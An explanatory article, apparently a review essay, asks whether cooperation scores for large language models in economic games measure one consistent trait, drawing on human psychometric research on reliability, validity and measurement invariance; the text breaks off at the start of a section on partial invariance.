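# Do AI Cooperation Benchmarks Measure the Same Thing Across Contexts?

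## What a cooperation score for an AI model is meant to show

Cooperation benchmarks measure how often a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, picks an action that helps others but leaves itself worse off. Companies now let these models negotiate, buy things and work in teams on people's behalf, often dealing with other models. Researchers therefore want to know in advance which models will act for the common good when they would gain more by being selfish. Most of the tests come from psychology and behavioural economics, where experimenters have used small games to study people since the 1950s. A test usually gives each model a single score.

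Some researchers describe cooperation scores in terms that suggest a trait of the model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured 25 models from seven developers, found cooperation rates between 1.5 and 71.5 per cent, and called the resulting profiles "strategic personalities". Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, conclude that "cooperative disposition is a distinct, measurable property of LLMs". Whether scores from different tests reflect a single disposition is a question about measurement, and researchers in psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, have debated similar questions for about a century.

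### The prisoner's dilemma and related games

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Affonso's models played for these points, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more points by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The partner can reason the same way, so two players who both follow this argument end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

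Any payoffs ranked in the same order make a prisoner's dilemma. *The Memory Curse* (2026), for instance, awards 300 points for defecting on a cooperator, 200 for mutual cooperation and 100 for mutual defection. The sizes still matter, because they determine how much a player gives up by cooperating. In Affonso's table, a player who cooperates gives up 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a player who cooperates always gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2.

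Repeating the game can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because the partner can respond to a defection in the next round. The best-known strategy for responding is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. But if both players know which round is the last, a selfish player defects in it because the partner can't respond. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

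Five other games turn up again and again:

- **Public goods game.** Each member of a group decides how much to pay into a shared account, and the experimenter multiplies the total and splits it evenly. With three players, 1 point each and a multiplier of 1.5, a contributed point returns only half a point to its contributor, yet everyone finishes with 1.5 points if all contribute.
- **Common-pool resource game.** Players take from a shared stock. In the version of Kumar and colleagues, ten players may each take up to 10 of 100 units, and the experimenters triple what remains and divide it. Each unit taken leaves the taker 0.7 points better off, but the players get 10 points each if all take the maximum and 30 each if nobody takes anything.
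- **Trust game.** One player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the receiver decides how much to send back.
- **Dictator game.** One player divides a sum with a recipient who has no say.
- **Ultimatum game.** One player proposes a division, and if the recipient refuses it, both get nothing.

The dictator game is not a social dilemma, because the giver loses each point they give and the total never grows. Benchmark builders often group it with social dilemmas anyway.

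### Four kinds of test

*Matrix game* tests present the payoffs to a model as bare text. Affonso labelled the two moves "Option J" and "Option F", shuffled the labels, and listed the moves of all earlier rounds in the prompt. The score is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which the model picks the cooperative option. Even in these tests, the tester has to decide which choices count as cooperative. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse*, players submit claims for money and only one particular claim counts as cooperation, so a model that picks the claim next to it scores the same as one that plays as selfishly as possible.

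*Written scenarios* present a game as a story. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 of them. In one, a defence minister must either limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice.

With *questionnaires*, the tester asks the model to describe itself, typically by rating its agreement with statements from 1 to 5. The statements mostly come from personality inventories for humans. In *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists, Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) see a clear advantage in using games instead, because anyone can claim to be generous on a form, but a player has to give up real money to be generous. That advantage is smaller with language models. A model gains nothing from the points in a prompt, so its choice to give them up is closer to a questionnaire answer than the same choice by a paid volunteer.

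In *team tasks*, several models, or several copies of one model, do a job together under shared limits, and the tester grades the result. These tasks have no explicit dilemma. Kumar and colleagues had teams share a budget while analysing data and writing scientific reports.

These tests yield a percentage of choices, an average rating and a grade for a report. All three can be called "cooperation", but they are different quantities.

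### What a cooperation rate can reflect

Take just the cooperation rate in one game. At least three different things can push it up.

A cooperation score may be meant to show willingness to give something up for others. The dictator game comes closest to isolating this, because the recipient cannot reward or punish the dictator's choice. According to Thielmann and colleagues, people give away about 30 per cent of the money in the dictator game but offer about 40 per cent in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse. The difference is probably due to fear of rejection, which a perfectly selfish player would also have.

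A cooperation score can also reflect a rule for answering a partner's moves, such as tit-for-tat, which a player can follow without concern for anyone. *SODE* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in models, has two measures meant to detect such rules: the gap between a model's cooperation with fair partners and with exploitative ones, and the drop in its cooperation after a betrayal. A gap near zero can mean that the model cooperates with everybody or with nobody, so the gap is useful only alongside the overall cooperation rate. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses machine learning to classify the intentions behind a model's moves in repeated games.

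A cooperation score can also reflect skill in understanding the rules and coordinating with others. In the weakest-link game, another of the games in Kumar and colleagues' set, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns twice the *lowest* effort in the group minus their own. If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10, and a player who drops to 9 earns only 9, so nobody has a selfish reason to choose less. But if one player chooses 3, those who chose 10 lose 4 points each. Low effort in this game therefore suggests that a player doubts the others or has not worked out the payoffs, and is hardly evidence of greed. Confusion can also inflate a score. Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) note that people in such games give money even to a computer, which suggests that not all giving is kindness.

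Two hypothetical models illustrate the problem. Both play Affonso's version of the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, without knowing when the game will end. Model A maximises the sum of the two payoffs. It always cooperates, because cooperating gives a sum of 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 5 rather than 2 against a defector. Model B plays tit-for-tat and gives no weight to its partner's payoff.

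Against a tit-for-tat partner, both models cooperate in all ten rounds. Both score 100 per cent.

Against a partner that always defects, Model A still cooperates ten times, earning 0 points while the partner earns 50. Model B cooperates once and then stops, so its cooperation rate is 10 per cent, and it earns 9 points to the partner's 14. A tester who saw only the original match would have had no evidence of this difference between the models.

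Averaging over both partners helps only somewhat. It gives Model A 100 per cent and Model B 55 per cent, but a third model that always picked the option printed first, regardless of its content, would also get 55 per cent if cooperation came first in 11 of the 20 rounds.

Real models show similar differences. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the final round, when no partner could retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9 per cent, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, and then dropped to zero. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7 per cent throughout. Gemini seems to have cooperated for the sake of future payoffs. Claude's pattern is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for this model, but concedes that the model may not apply backward induction to such choices. The final-round rate cannot show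 whether the cause is willingness to cooperate or a lack of strategic skill.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, try to identify the causes of a model's behavior by scoring its stated reasons and messages as well as its moves. They warn that the cooperation rate alone can make opportunism look like goodwill. Their method only partly solves this problem, because another language model grades the reasons, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

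### Constructs, reliability and validity

In psychometrics, the *construct* is the attribute that testers want to measure, here cooperativeness. An *item* is one scored decision or question, such as a round of a game or a statement on a form. Testers can't observe cooperativeness directly, so they infer it from responses to the items. If AI models that cooperate on one item also tend to cooperate on the others, a statistical model can summarise the pattern with a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity estimated from the responses.

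Such a pattern does not show what the latent variable is. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that scores on several intelligence benchmarks may rise together merely because some models are bigger and had more training data. Scores on cooperation items that demand a lot of arithmetic could rise together for the same reason.

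*Reliability* is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. *Validity*, roughly, is whether the score measures what testers take it to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model might answer 4 to every item on a questionnaire with six statements such as "I help others" and six reversed ones such as "I look after myself first". The scorer flips the reversed items, so that 4 becomes 2, and the average is 3 every time, but this stable score carries no information about cooperation. It also falls within the human range that Sühr and colleagues cite, from a reference sample in which people's averages on five personality traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66. They report that models trained to follow instructions do tend to repeat one answer in this way.

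Psychometricians disagree about what validity is. The professional standards for testing in the United States, quoted in Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016), define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reject this definition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argue that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This is a demanding standard for a cooperation benchmark, because models would need to have an attribute of cooperativeness that drives their choices. If willingness to cooperate drives one model's choices and a tit-for-tat strategy drives another's, the cooperation rate does not meet the standard.

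Kane, of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, argues that testers validate an interpretation or a use of the scores, never the test itself, and that support for an interpretation does not carry over to a use. Suppose a model cooperates in 70 per cent of rounds in some prisoner's dilemma. Inferring that it will cooperate about as often in another batch of identical games requires little more than a check on reliability. Inferring that it will share a computing budget fairly with other models requires far more evidence, and could be wrong even if the first inference is right. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, notes that validity comes in degrees for Kane, while for Borsboom and colleagues a test is either valid or not.

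Each view has a weakness. *Truth and evidence in validity theory*, a reply to Kane, gives the example of phlogiston, the substance that 18th-century chemists thought escaped from burning things. They had strong evidence for their measurements of it by the standards of the day, so Kane's account would seem to make their interpretations valid, although phlogiston did not exist. Cooperativeness in language models could also turn out not to exist. The causal view is difficult to apply in practice because it is hard to show that an unobserved attribute causes anything. Statistical models that compare individuals cannot show this alone. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues argue that a latent variable which explains differences between individuals need not describe any process within one of them. A single dimension might rank 25 language models neatly without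 existing as a mechanism in any of them.

The causal standard is easier to approach with language models than with people. Sühr and colleagues observe that testers can change one detail of a question, put it to the same model again, and see what the change does. This works less well with a human volunteer, who would remember the first version.

The causal view is more useful than Kane's for judging whether two benchmarks measure the same thing, because "the same thing" has to refer to something. Kane's view is better for deciding what a score can be used for.

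### Three ways in which scores can change

Cooperation scores can change in three ways when testers switch contexts by varying the story, language, partner or game. In this invented example, three models take a first test and then one of three possible second tests. The figures are cooperation scores in per cent.

| | First test | Second test: lower level | Second test: new order | Second test: new meaning |
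|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Model Q | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Model R | 40 | 10 | 80 | 40 |

A *change in level* shifts the average. Here every model drops by 30 points, as might happen if the tester doubled the reward for defecting. P and R could still differ because of their willingness to give up reward, though they would now have to give up more. Sühr and colleagues describe a real case from image recognition, in which researchers rebuilt two standard sets of test images and the models' accuracy changed but their ranking held. They add that such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, a condition that language models from rival companies do not meet.

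A *change in order* leaves the average at 60 but reverses the ranking. Anyone who chose P as the most cooperative model would have chosen wrongly for the second context. The test might measure a different construct there. P might also react more strongly than R to some feature of the new setting, or, if the tests were short, the change might be due to chance.

The last column shows a *change in what the score measures*, which readers can't detect from the numbers. Suppose the first test was a dictator game and the second a weakest-link game, with each score converted to a percentage of the maximum. The first score would mostly reflect willingness to give, and the second mostly skill at coordination. If the most generous model also happened to be the most skilled, the two columns would match perfectly.

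Two benchmarks measure the same thing if the same differences between models produce the scores in both contexts. Averages and rankings are easy to collect, but they are only indirect evidence of this. A fall in the average does not prove that the benchmarks measure different things, nor does a stable ranking prove that they measure the same thing. A direct answer requires looking at how equally cooperative models score on individual items.

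## How far cooperation is a stable trait in people

Psychologists tested people for cooperativeness long before anyone tested a language model, and their results show how much consistency to expect. A *trait* is a disposition on which people rank in roughly the same order across situations. If cooperativeness is a trait, the people who give most in one game should also tend to give most in another.

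Researchers usually express such consistency as a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. If scores follow a bell curve and we compare two people picked at random, the one who scores higher on the first measure will also score higher on the second 50 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0, 56 per cent at 0.2, 60 per cent at 0.3, 67 per cent at 0.5 and 80 per cent at 0.8.

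### The person-situation debate

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that traits are poor guides to behaviour. He reviewed decades of studies and found that what people did in one situation rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what they did in another. He concluded that situations matter far more than most theories of personality had assumed.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that these studies had mostly compared single acts. Chance has a large influence on a single act, as it does on the answer to a single exam question. Epstein had volunteers record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. Records from one day usually correlated weakly with those from another, but averages over many days correlated strongly.

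A standard formula in psychometrics shows why. If single acts correlate with one another at *r*, two separate averages of *k* acts each correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, averages of 8 acts correlate at 0.67 and averages of 30 acts at 0.88. The acts themselves are as unpredictable as before. Epstein's reply therefore leaves Mischel's point about single acts standing, and the two men were partly answering different questions. (Mischel later argued that people are also consistent in how their behaviour changes from one situation to the next, a pattern known as an if-then profile.)

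*The Origins of Reputation* found that personality shaped how people negotiated, but the effect appeared only when the researchers measured behaviour across several negotiations.

### The "cooperative phenotype"

The best-known case for a general trait of cooperation comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014). They had 576 people play one round each of four cooperation games: the dictator game, the public goods game and both roles in the trust game. The same people also played games in which they could punish others, to test whether the researchers had found something specific to cooperation. Punishing usually costs the punisher money, so a player who cared little about money would both give and punish freely.

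The researchers used factor analysis, a method that groups scores that rise and fall together and summarises each group with a latent variable, or factor. The cooperation games fell into one group and the punishment games into another. The researchers concluded that people have a general and lasting inclination to give something up to benefit others, and named it the "cooperative phenotype", after the biologists' word for an organism's observable characteristics. They did not treat the games as interchangeable, because some also depend on other things, for example what a player expects of others or a preference for equality.

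A much larger follow-up, *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017), found mostly weaker links among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Giving in the dictator game correlated with contributions to a public good at 0.31 in the American sample, which the paper describes as similar to the 2014 result. The correlation was 0.22 in Norway, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden. In Norway, where the participants came from a panel drawn from the population register, choices in a prisoner's dilemma correlated at only 0.13 with public goods contributions and at 0.05 with dictator giving, which is indistinguishable from zero.

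The Norwegians played two different games about four months later. Reigstad and colleagues compared people who had given nothing in either of the first two games with those who had given everything in both. The first group now cooperated at a rate of about 30 per cent and the second at about 60, so a gap of 100 points had shrunk to about 30. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because the researchers had picked people at the extremes, and some of them had given nothing or everything by chance.

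They also measured how much each person had changed and classed 71 per cent of the Norwegian and American participants as highly stable. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person could move by almost a third of the scale and still count as highly stable. A group in which everyone always gave half would also score as perfectly stable, even though its members didn't differ from one another.

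### One general factor and several narrow ones

Peysakhovich and colleagues' conclusion has two parts: a shared disposition influences every game, and each game has other influences of its own. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, point out that this implies a particular statistical model, which the 2014 team did not fit. In a *bifactor* model each decision is a weighted sum:

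decision = *a* × *G* + *b* × *S* + error

*G* is the player's level on a general factor that affects all the games. *S* is the player's level on a factor specific to one game, such as a belief about whether strangers repay trust. The weights *a* and *b*, called *loadings*, describe how strongly each factor affects the decision. The version of this model that McAuliffe and colleagues used needs at least three decisions for each specific factor, but the 2014 participants made only one decision per game.

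The new study had 276 participants in Miami, mostly students. They played six rounds as dictator, six as sender in the trust game and six as receiver, for stakes of up to a dollar. They also rated their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and friends and relatives rated most participants on the same questionnaires.

A statistical model with a single factor fitted the 18 decisions badly, which rules out the simplest theory, that the games all measure one trait and differ only by chance. A model with one factor per game fitted well, and its three factors correlated at between 0.53 and 0.63. The bifactor model necessarily fitted well too, because it is a rearrangement of the three-factor model. The researchers had to choose which game would define the general factor, and they chose returns in the trust game on theoretical grounds, since either of the other games would have given the same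 fit. The game decisions alone therefore could not show that a broad trait exists.

A better test was whether the general factor predicted anything outside the games. Single games were poor predictors. For example, dictator giving correlated at 0.04 with people's ratings of their own altruism and at 0.03 with their friends' ratings. The general factor correlated more strongly with self-ratings and friends' ratings, at 0.20 and 0.17 for altruism and 0.21 and 0.19 for trust. For trustworthiness, it correlated at 0.33 with friends' ratings but at only 0.14 with self-ratings, and the weaker correlation could be chance.

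These results mostly disappeared when 200 of the participants came back at least a week later. People ranked similarly within each task on both visits, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71. But the general factor from the second visit correlated at 0.00 with self-rated trust and 0.04 with friends' ratings of trust, and no longer clearly predicted altruism. Only its correlation with friends' ratings of trustworthiness remained, at 0.24. People also became less generous, with dictators giving 36 per cent of their money on the first visit and 29 per cent on the second.

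McAuliffe and colleagues hypothesize that newcomers bring habits from daily life, where a reputation for sharing benefits them, and then learn that anonymous games don't reward sharing in this way. The smaller second sample may also be part of the explanation. If they are right, the same games measured something different the second time, even though the players' ranking had hardly changed. Language models' training data presumably includes a lot about these games, so even a model's first round may be more like a practised player's than a newcomer's.

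Researchers also disagree about whether correlations of this size are evidence of a trait. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) found an average correlation of 0.22 between seven games. They squared it, as statisticians often do, and concluded that behaviour in one game explains less than 5 per cent of the variation in another. McAuliffe and colleagues reply that the square does not measure how much a general factor explains. If such a factor has the same loading *a* in two games, nothing else connects them, and all scores are in standard units, the correlation between the games is *a* × *a*. This is also the share of the variation in each game that the factor explains, so a correlation of 0.22 would mean that the factor explains 22 per cent.

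The algebra is right, but it assumes the common cause is a broad trait. The games also have anonymous partners and unearned money in common, and a narrow reaction to those features could produce the same 0.22.

### What averaging can and cannot do

Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, tested Epstein's argument on games directly. They analysed 178 Belgian psychology students, who played eight versions each of the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a common-pool game, with different stakes and payoffs. The students also answered twelve measures of everyday helpfulness. These covered matters such as registering as a blood donor, giving to charity, and taking the train instead of the car. The average correlations between games and everyday measures were:

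| | One trial, one everyday measure | Eight trials averaged, one everyday measure | Eight trials averaged, all twelve measures combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| **Public goods game** | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| **Common-pool game** | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Averaging over trials helped most in the prisoner's dilemma, somewhat in the public goods game and hardly at all in the common-pool game, where the small gain could be due to chance. Haesevoets and colleagues attribute the larger gain in the prisoner's dilemma to its format, since players choose only whether to cooperate, while in the other two games they pick an amount.

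The reliability figures in the study fit this explanation. They imply that two trials of the prisoner's dilemma correlated at only about 0.33 on average, compared with 0.62 for the common-pool game and 0.75 for the public goods game. A student's eight public goods decisions were so similar that averaging them removed little noise. Averaging *k* trials that correlate at *r* multiplies their correlation with an outside measure by √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)). For eight trials, the multiplier is 1.55 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1.22 in the common-pool game and 1.13 in the public goods game.

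The formula also puts a limit on how much adding trials can help. Single trials correlated with the combined everyday measure at 0.18 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.10 in the common-pool game and 0.25 in the public goods game. With an unlimited number of trials, these correlations would rise only to about 0.31, 0.13 and 0.29. The eight trials the students played had already produced most of that increase.

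It is unclear why the common-pool game did so badly. Haesevoets and colleagues suggest their students were too cooperative in it, since they left 68 per cent of the pool untouched. But the amounts students took varied nearly as much as their public goods contributions, so a lack of differences between people doesn't convincingly explain the result. The researchers also suggest that students may recognise overfishing and pollution in the game and have learned to avoid such behaviour.

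More rounds of one game can only make the measurement of that game more precise. Measuring a broad trait requires averaging over different kinds of situations. McAuliffe and colleagues argue that composites of several anonymous money games, which are used in their own field, combine similar behaviour in similar situations, so probably only a small part of such a composite reflects a broad disposition.

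### Personality and cooperative play

If a broad disposition influences play, personality questionnaires should predict how people play. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined the results of 770 studies that related 51 traits to behaviour in six games. Honesty-humility, a tendency to be sincere and fair even when one could exploit others, had the strongest results among the broad traits. It correlated with giving in the dictator game (0.26), returning money in the trust game (0.22) and cooperation in social dilemmas (0.18). It correlated more weakly with sending money in the trust game (0.11), making offers in the ultimatum game (0.09) and accepting or refusing those offers (0.02).

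The researchers had predicted roughly this order. Their theory is that a trait affects behaviour only if the situation lets people act on it. Honesty-humility makes a difference when a dictator can exploit a helpless partner, whereas a player who can only accept or refuse an offer has nobody to exploit. The type of game accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the correlations for honesty-humility.

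Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" traits in the most widely used model of personality, was more weakly linked to behaviour in the games. It correlated at 0.16 with dictator giving, 0.13 with returning money in the trust game and between 0.07 and 0.09 with behaviour in the other games. A smaller meta-analysis with almost the same title, *Personality and prosocial behavior*, covered 15 experiments and also found a positive link for agreeableness, as well as one for openness to experience and none for the other three traits.

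Thielmann and colleagues also compared games played for real money with hypothetical ones. For almost all the traits they could check, the correlations were virtually the same. This is mildly reassuring for tests of language models, which always play for imaginary points, although the people in hypothetical games, unlike the models, had experience of losing money.

### The name of the game

If cooperation is a strong trait, people who know a player should be able to predict what the player will do. Liberman, Samuels and Ross tested this in *The Name of the Game* (2004). Dormitory advisers at an American university named students they thought were especially likely to cooperate or to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. These students then played the game, which the experimenters called the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others, with the same payoffs. Students cooperated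 about twice as often when it was called the "Community Game", but the advisers' predictions did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected.

Changing a game's name is a form of *framing*, which means describing a game differently without changing its payoffs. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, a later study of the public goods game, reports that several other experiments also found more cooperation under a "community" label than under "Wall Street" or "stock market". The label also seems to change what players expect their partners to do.

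Expectations may even be the main cause. In a sequential experiment reported in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), contributions were *higher* under the Wall Street name, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' beliefs about one another. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, found that describing the choice as giving or as taking changed behaviour in the first game but not in the second. This also fits an explanation based on expectations, because a dictator doesn't need to guess what the other person will do.

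The 2004 experiment showed that a game's label can change how much people cooperate. It did not prove that situations overwhelm character, as is often claimed, because the players' order from most to least cooperative may have stayed the same. The failure of the advisers' predictions is evidence against a strong trait, but only weak evidence against a modest one, because the advisers had to predict behaviour in a single game. When McAuliffe and colleagues compared friends' ratings with behaviour in each of their games, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.22. They needed 276 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, and Liberman and colleagues had far fewer players.

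### How stable cooperation is

How consistently people cooperate depends on what researchers compare and how much they average. The last column gives the approximate chance that, of two people, the one who is more cooperative on one measure is also more cooperative on the other.

| Comparison | Averaging | Correlation | Same person higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, a week or more apart (McAuliffe and colleagues) | Mostly six rounds per visit | 0.60 to 0.71 | 70 to 75% |
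| Two different games (Reigstad and colleagues) | None | 0.05 to 0.31 | 52 to 60% |
| Two different games (McAuliffe and colleagues) | Six rounds each, with chance error removed statistically | 0.53 to 0.63 | 68 to 72% |
| Game and everyday helpfulness (Haesevoets and colleagues) | None | 0.07 to 0.15 | 52 to 55% |
| Game and everyday helpfulness (Haesevoets and colleagues) | Eight trials, twelve everyday measures | 0.12 to 0.28 | 54 to 59% |

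Other studies give similar figures. Thielmann and colleagues report that the typical correlation is 0.70 to 0.80 when people play the same game on two occasions and about 0.40 when they play different games. Haesevoets and colleagues cite a review by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) in which the average correlation between behaviour in games and behaviour outside the laboratory was 0.14.

People are fairly consistent when they repeat a task, and moderately consistent across similar games if researchers average over several rounds. A game score is only slightly better than chance at identifying which of two people is more cooperative outside the laboratory. People probably have a general disposition to cooperate, but it explains only a small part of what they do in a particular game.

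Unlike a person, a language model can play the same game thousands of times at little cost, so random variation in its scores is unlikely to explain a low correlation between two well-run benchmarks. But there are far fewer models than people to compare. Affonso's study covered 25, and with that number an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.62. A study that size could easily miss a trait as strong as the human one.

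## Measurement invariance and when scores from two contexts can be compared

Psychometricians check whether a test measures the same thing in two contexts by testing for *measurement invariance*, which holds when equally cooperative respondents have the same expected responses in every group or context.

The usual definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to Mellenbergh:

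*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*)

Here *x* stands for the responses, *w* for the respondent's value on the latent variable, *v* for the respondent's group, and *F* for the probability distribution of the responses. The equation holds if, once a tester knows how cooperative a respondent is, learning its group doesn't help predict its answers.

Under this definition, groups can still differ in average cooperativeness. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, point out that invariance makes scores comparable, not equal, and that without it two groups with the same score may differ in the trait being measured. Invariance also applies only to the groups researchers compared. Meredith notes that a test may work the same way for men and women but not for different age groups within each sex. A cooperation test could likewise work the same way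 for American and Chinese models as a whole but not for two American providers. Testers also cannot form the groups from the scores, for instance by splitting models into high and low cooperators, because the split would depend partly on the errors in those scores.

### A worked example

Most invariance tests assume that each item follows a straight line:

score = intercept + loading × latent value + error

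The *intercept* is the expected score when the latent value is zero, and the loading is how much the expected score rises for each additional unit of the latent variable. The latent variable has no natural scale, so researchers set one. In this invented example, 0 is the average for a reference group of models, and one unit is one standard deviation in that group.

Suppose testers measure cooperation rates in an abstract game and in a workplace story with the same payoffs.

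| | Abstract game | Workplace story |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Loading | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected score at latent value 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected score at latent value 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Expected score at latent value 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A model at latent value 1 cooperates in 30 per cent of its decisions in the game and 60 per cent in the story, although its disposition is the same in both. Every other model also gains 30 points in the story, so the ranking is the same in both contexts. But comparing one model's story score with another's game score can reverse their order. If one laboratory published a score of 40 per cent from the story and another published 30 per cent from the game, the first model would look more cooperative, even though its latent value is 0 and the second model's is 1.

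If the loading in the story were 0 instead, every model would have an expected score of 0.40 there, whatever its latent value, and any differences between models would come from error. The story would not measure the trait, even though an average of 0.40 looks normal.

The last case restores the loading to 0.20 and lowers the workplace intercept to 0.20 for one provider only, perhaps because it trained its models to be cautious about workplace tasks. That provider's model at latent value 1 now scores 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, the same as a rival at latent value 0 and below a rival at 0.5, which scores 0.50. The abstract game would have ranked all three correctly, with scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 in the same order.

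A tester who only wants to rank the models can accept intercepts that differ between contexts, because a shift that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranking. Intercepts that differ between providers are not acceptable, since they can shift some providers' scores more than others and reverse the ranking.

The equation gives a model at latent value 4 an expected score of 1.20 in the story, but a cooperation rate cannot exceed 1. A straight line is reasonable only in the middle of the range, and psychometricians usually fit S-shaped curves to single yes-or-no choices.

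### Why one item is not enough

In the example we knew the intercepts. A real tester sees only that a model scored 0.30 in the game and 0.60 in the story, which a change in the model's latent value would explain equally well. If the intercept had stayed at 0.10 and the latent value had risen from 1 to 2.5, the story score would also be 0.10 + 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.60.

Comparing several items can help show whether an intercept has changed. If three items have loadings of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, a rise of 1.5 in the latent value should raise their scores by 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15. If all three scores rise by 0.30 instead, the third rose more than its loading implies, so its intercept must have changed.

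But a story could also raise the scores by exactly 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15 for some other reason. For example, models might recognise an ethics test and give more agreeable answers throughout. No statistical test of invariance would detect this bias, because these tests find items that behave differently from the rest, and here all the items share the bias in proportion to their loadings.

### Four levels of invariance

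Researchers distinguish four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| **Configural** | Which items reflect the latent variable | Nothing yet |
| **Metric** | Also the loadings | Relationships with other variables |
| **Scalar** | Also the intercepts | Group averages |
| **Strict** | Also the variance of the errors | Group averages |

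The game and the story in the table of scores have metric invariance but not scalar invariance. A 20-point gap between two models reflects one unit of cooperativeness in both contexts, so a researcher could compare how strongly cooperativeness is related to other measures, such as team report grades. Without scalar invariance, comparing average levels of cooperativeness between the two contexts would be a mistake. If the story's loading is 0, even configural invariance fails.

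Researchers test these levels by fitting a series of increasingly strict statistical models. They first let every group have its own loadings and intercepts, and check that this model fits acceptably. Then they force the loadings to be equal across groups and check how much worse the model fits. If the fit barely changes, they accept metric invariance, force the intercepts to be equal as well, and compare the fit again.

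In large samples, the older chi-square test for loss of fit rejects invariance over trivial differences, so researchers now mostly use fit indices. A perfect fit has a comparative fit index (CFI) of 1 and a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of 0, and worse fits have a lower CFI and a higher RMSEA. A common rule is to accept the stricter version if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

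These limits are conventions. *Measurement invariance of the satisfaction with leisure satisfaction scale* gives them for samples of more than 300, and *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of young children's dental health, notes that researchers do not agree on the best index or the cut-offs. The choice may matter, since *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed published tests and found that studies reporting such indices also tended to report higher levels of invariance.

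Researchers also disagree about whether they need the strict level. Leitgöb and colleagues say it has no direct consequences for comparing averages, and most studies skip it. Wu, Li and Zumbo consider it necessary. Meredith requires it so that selection is fair. Suppose two models from different providers both have an expected score of 0.30, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for the first and 0.15 for the second. If a buyer accepts any model that scores above 0.50, the first would almost never pass, while the second would pass 9 per cent of the time. Testers can shrink the random part of these errors by running a model more often, but not the part that comes from a model reacting oddly to one particular story, because it will do so in every run.

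### When full invariance fails

Full invariance is rare in surveys of people, so researchers have developed ways to compare groups without it.

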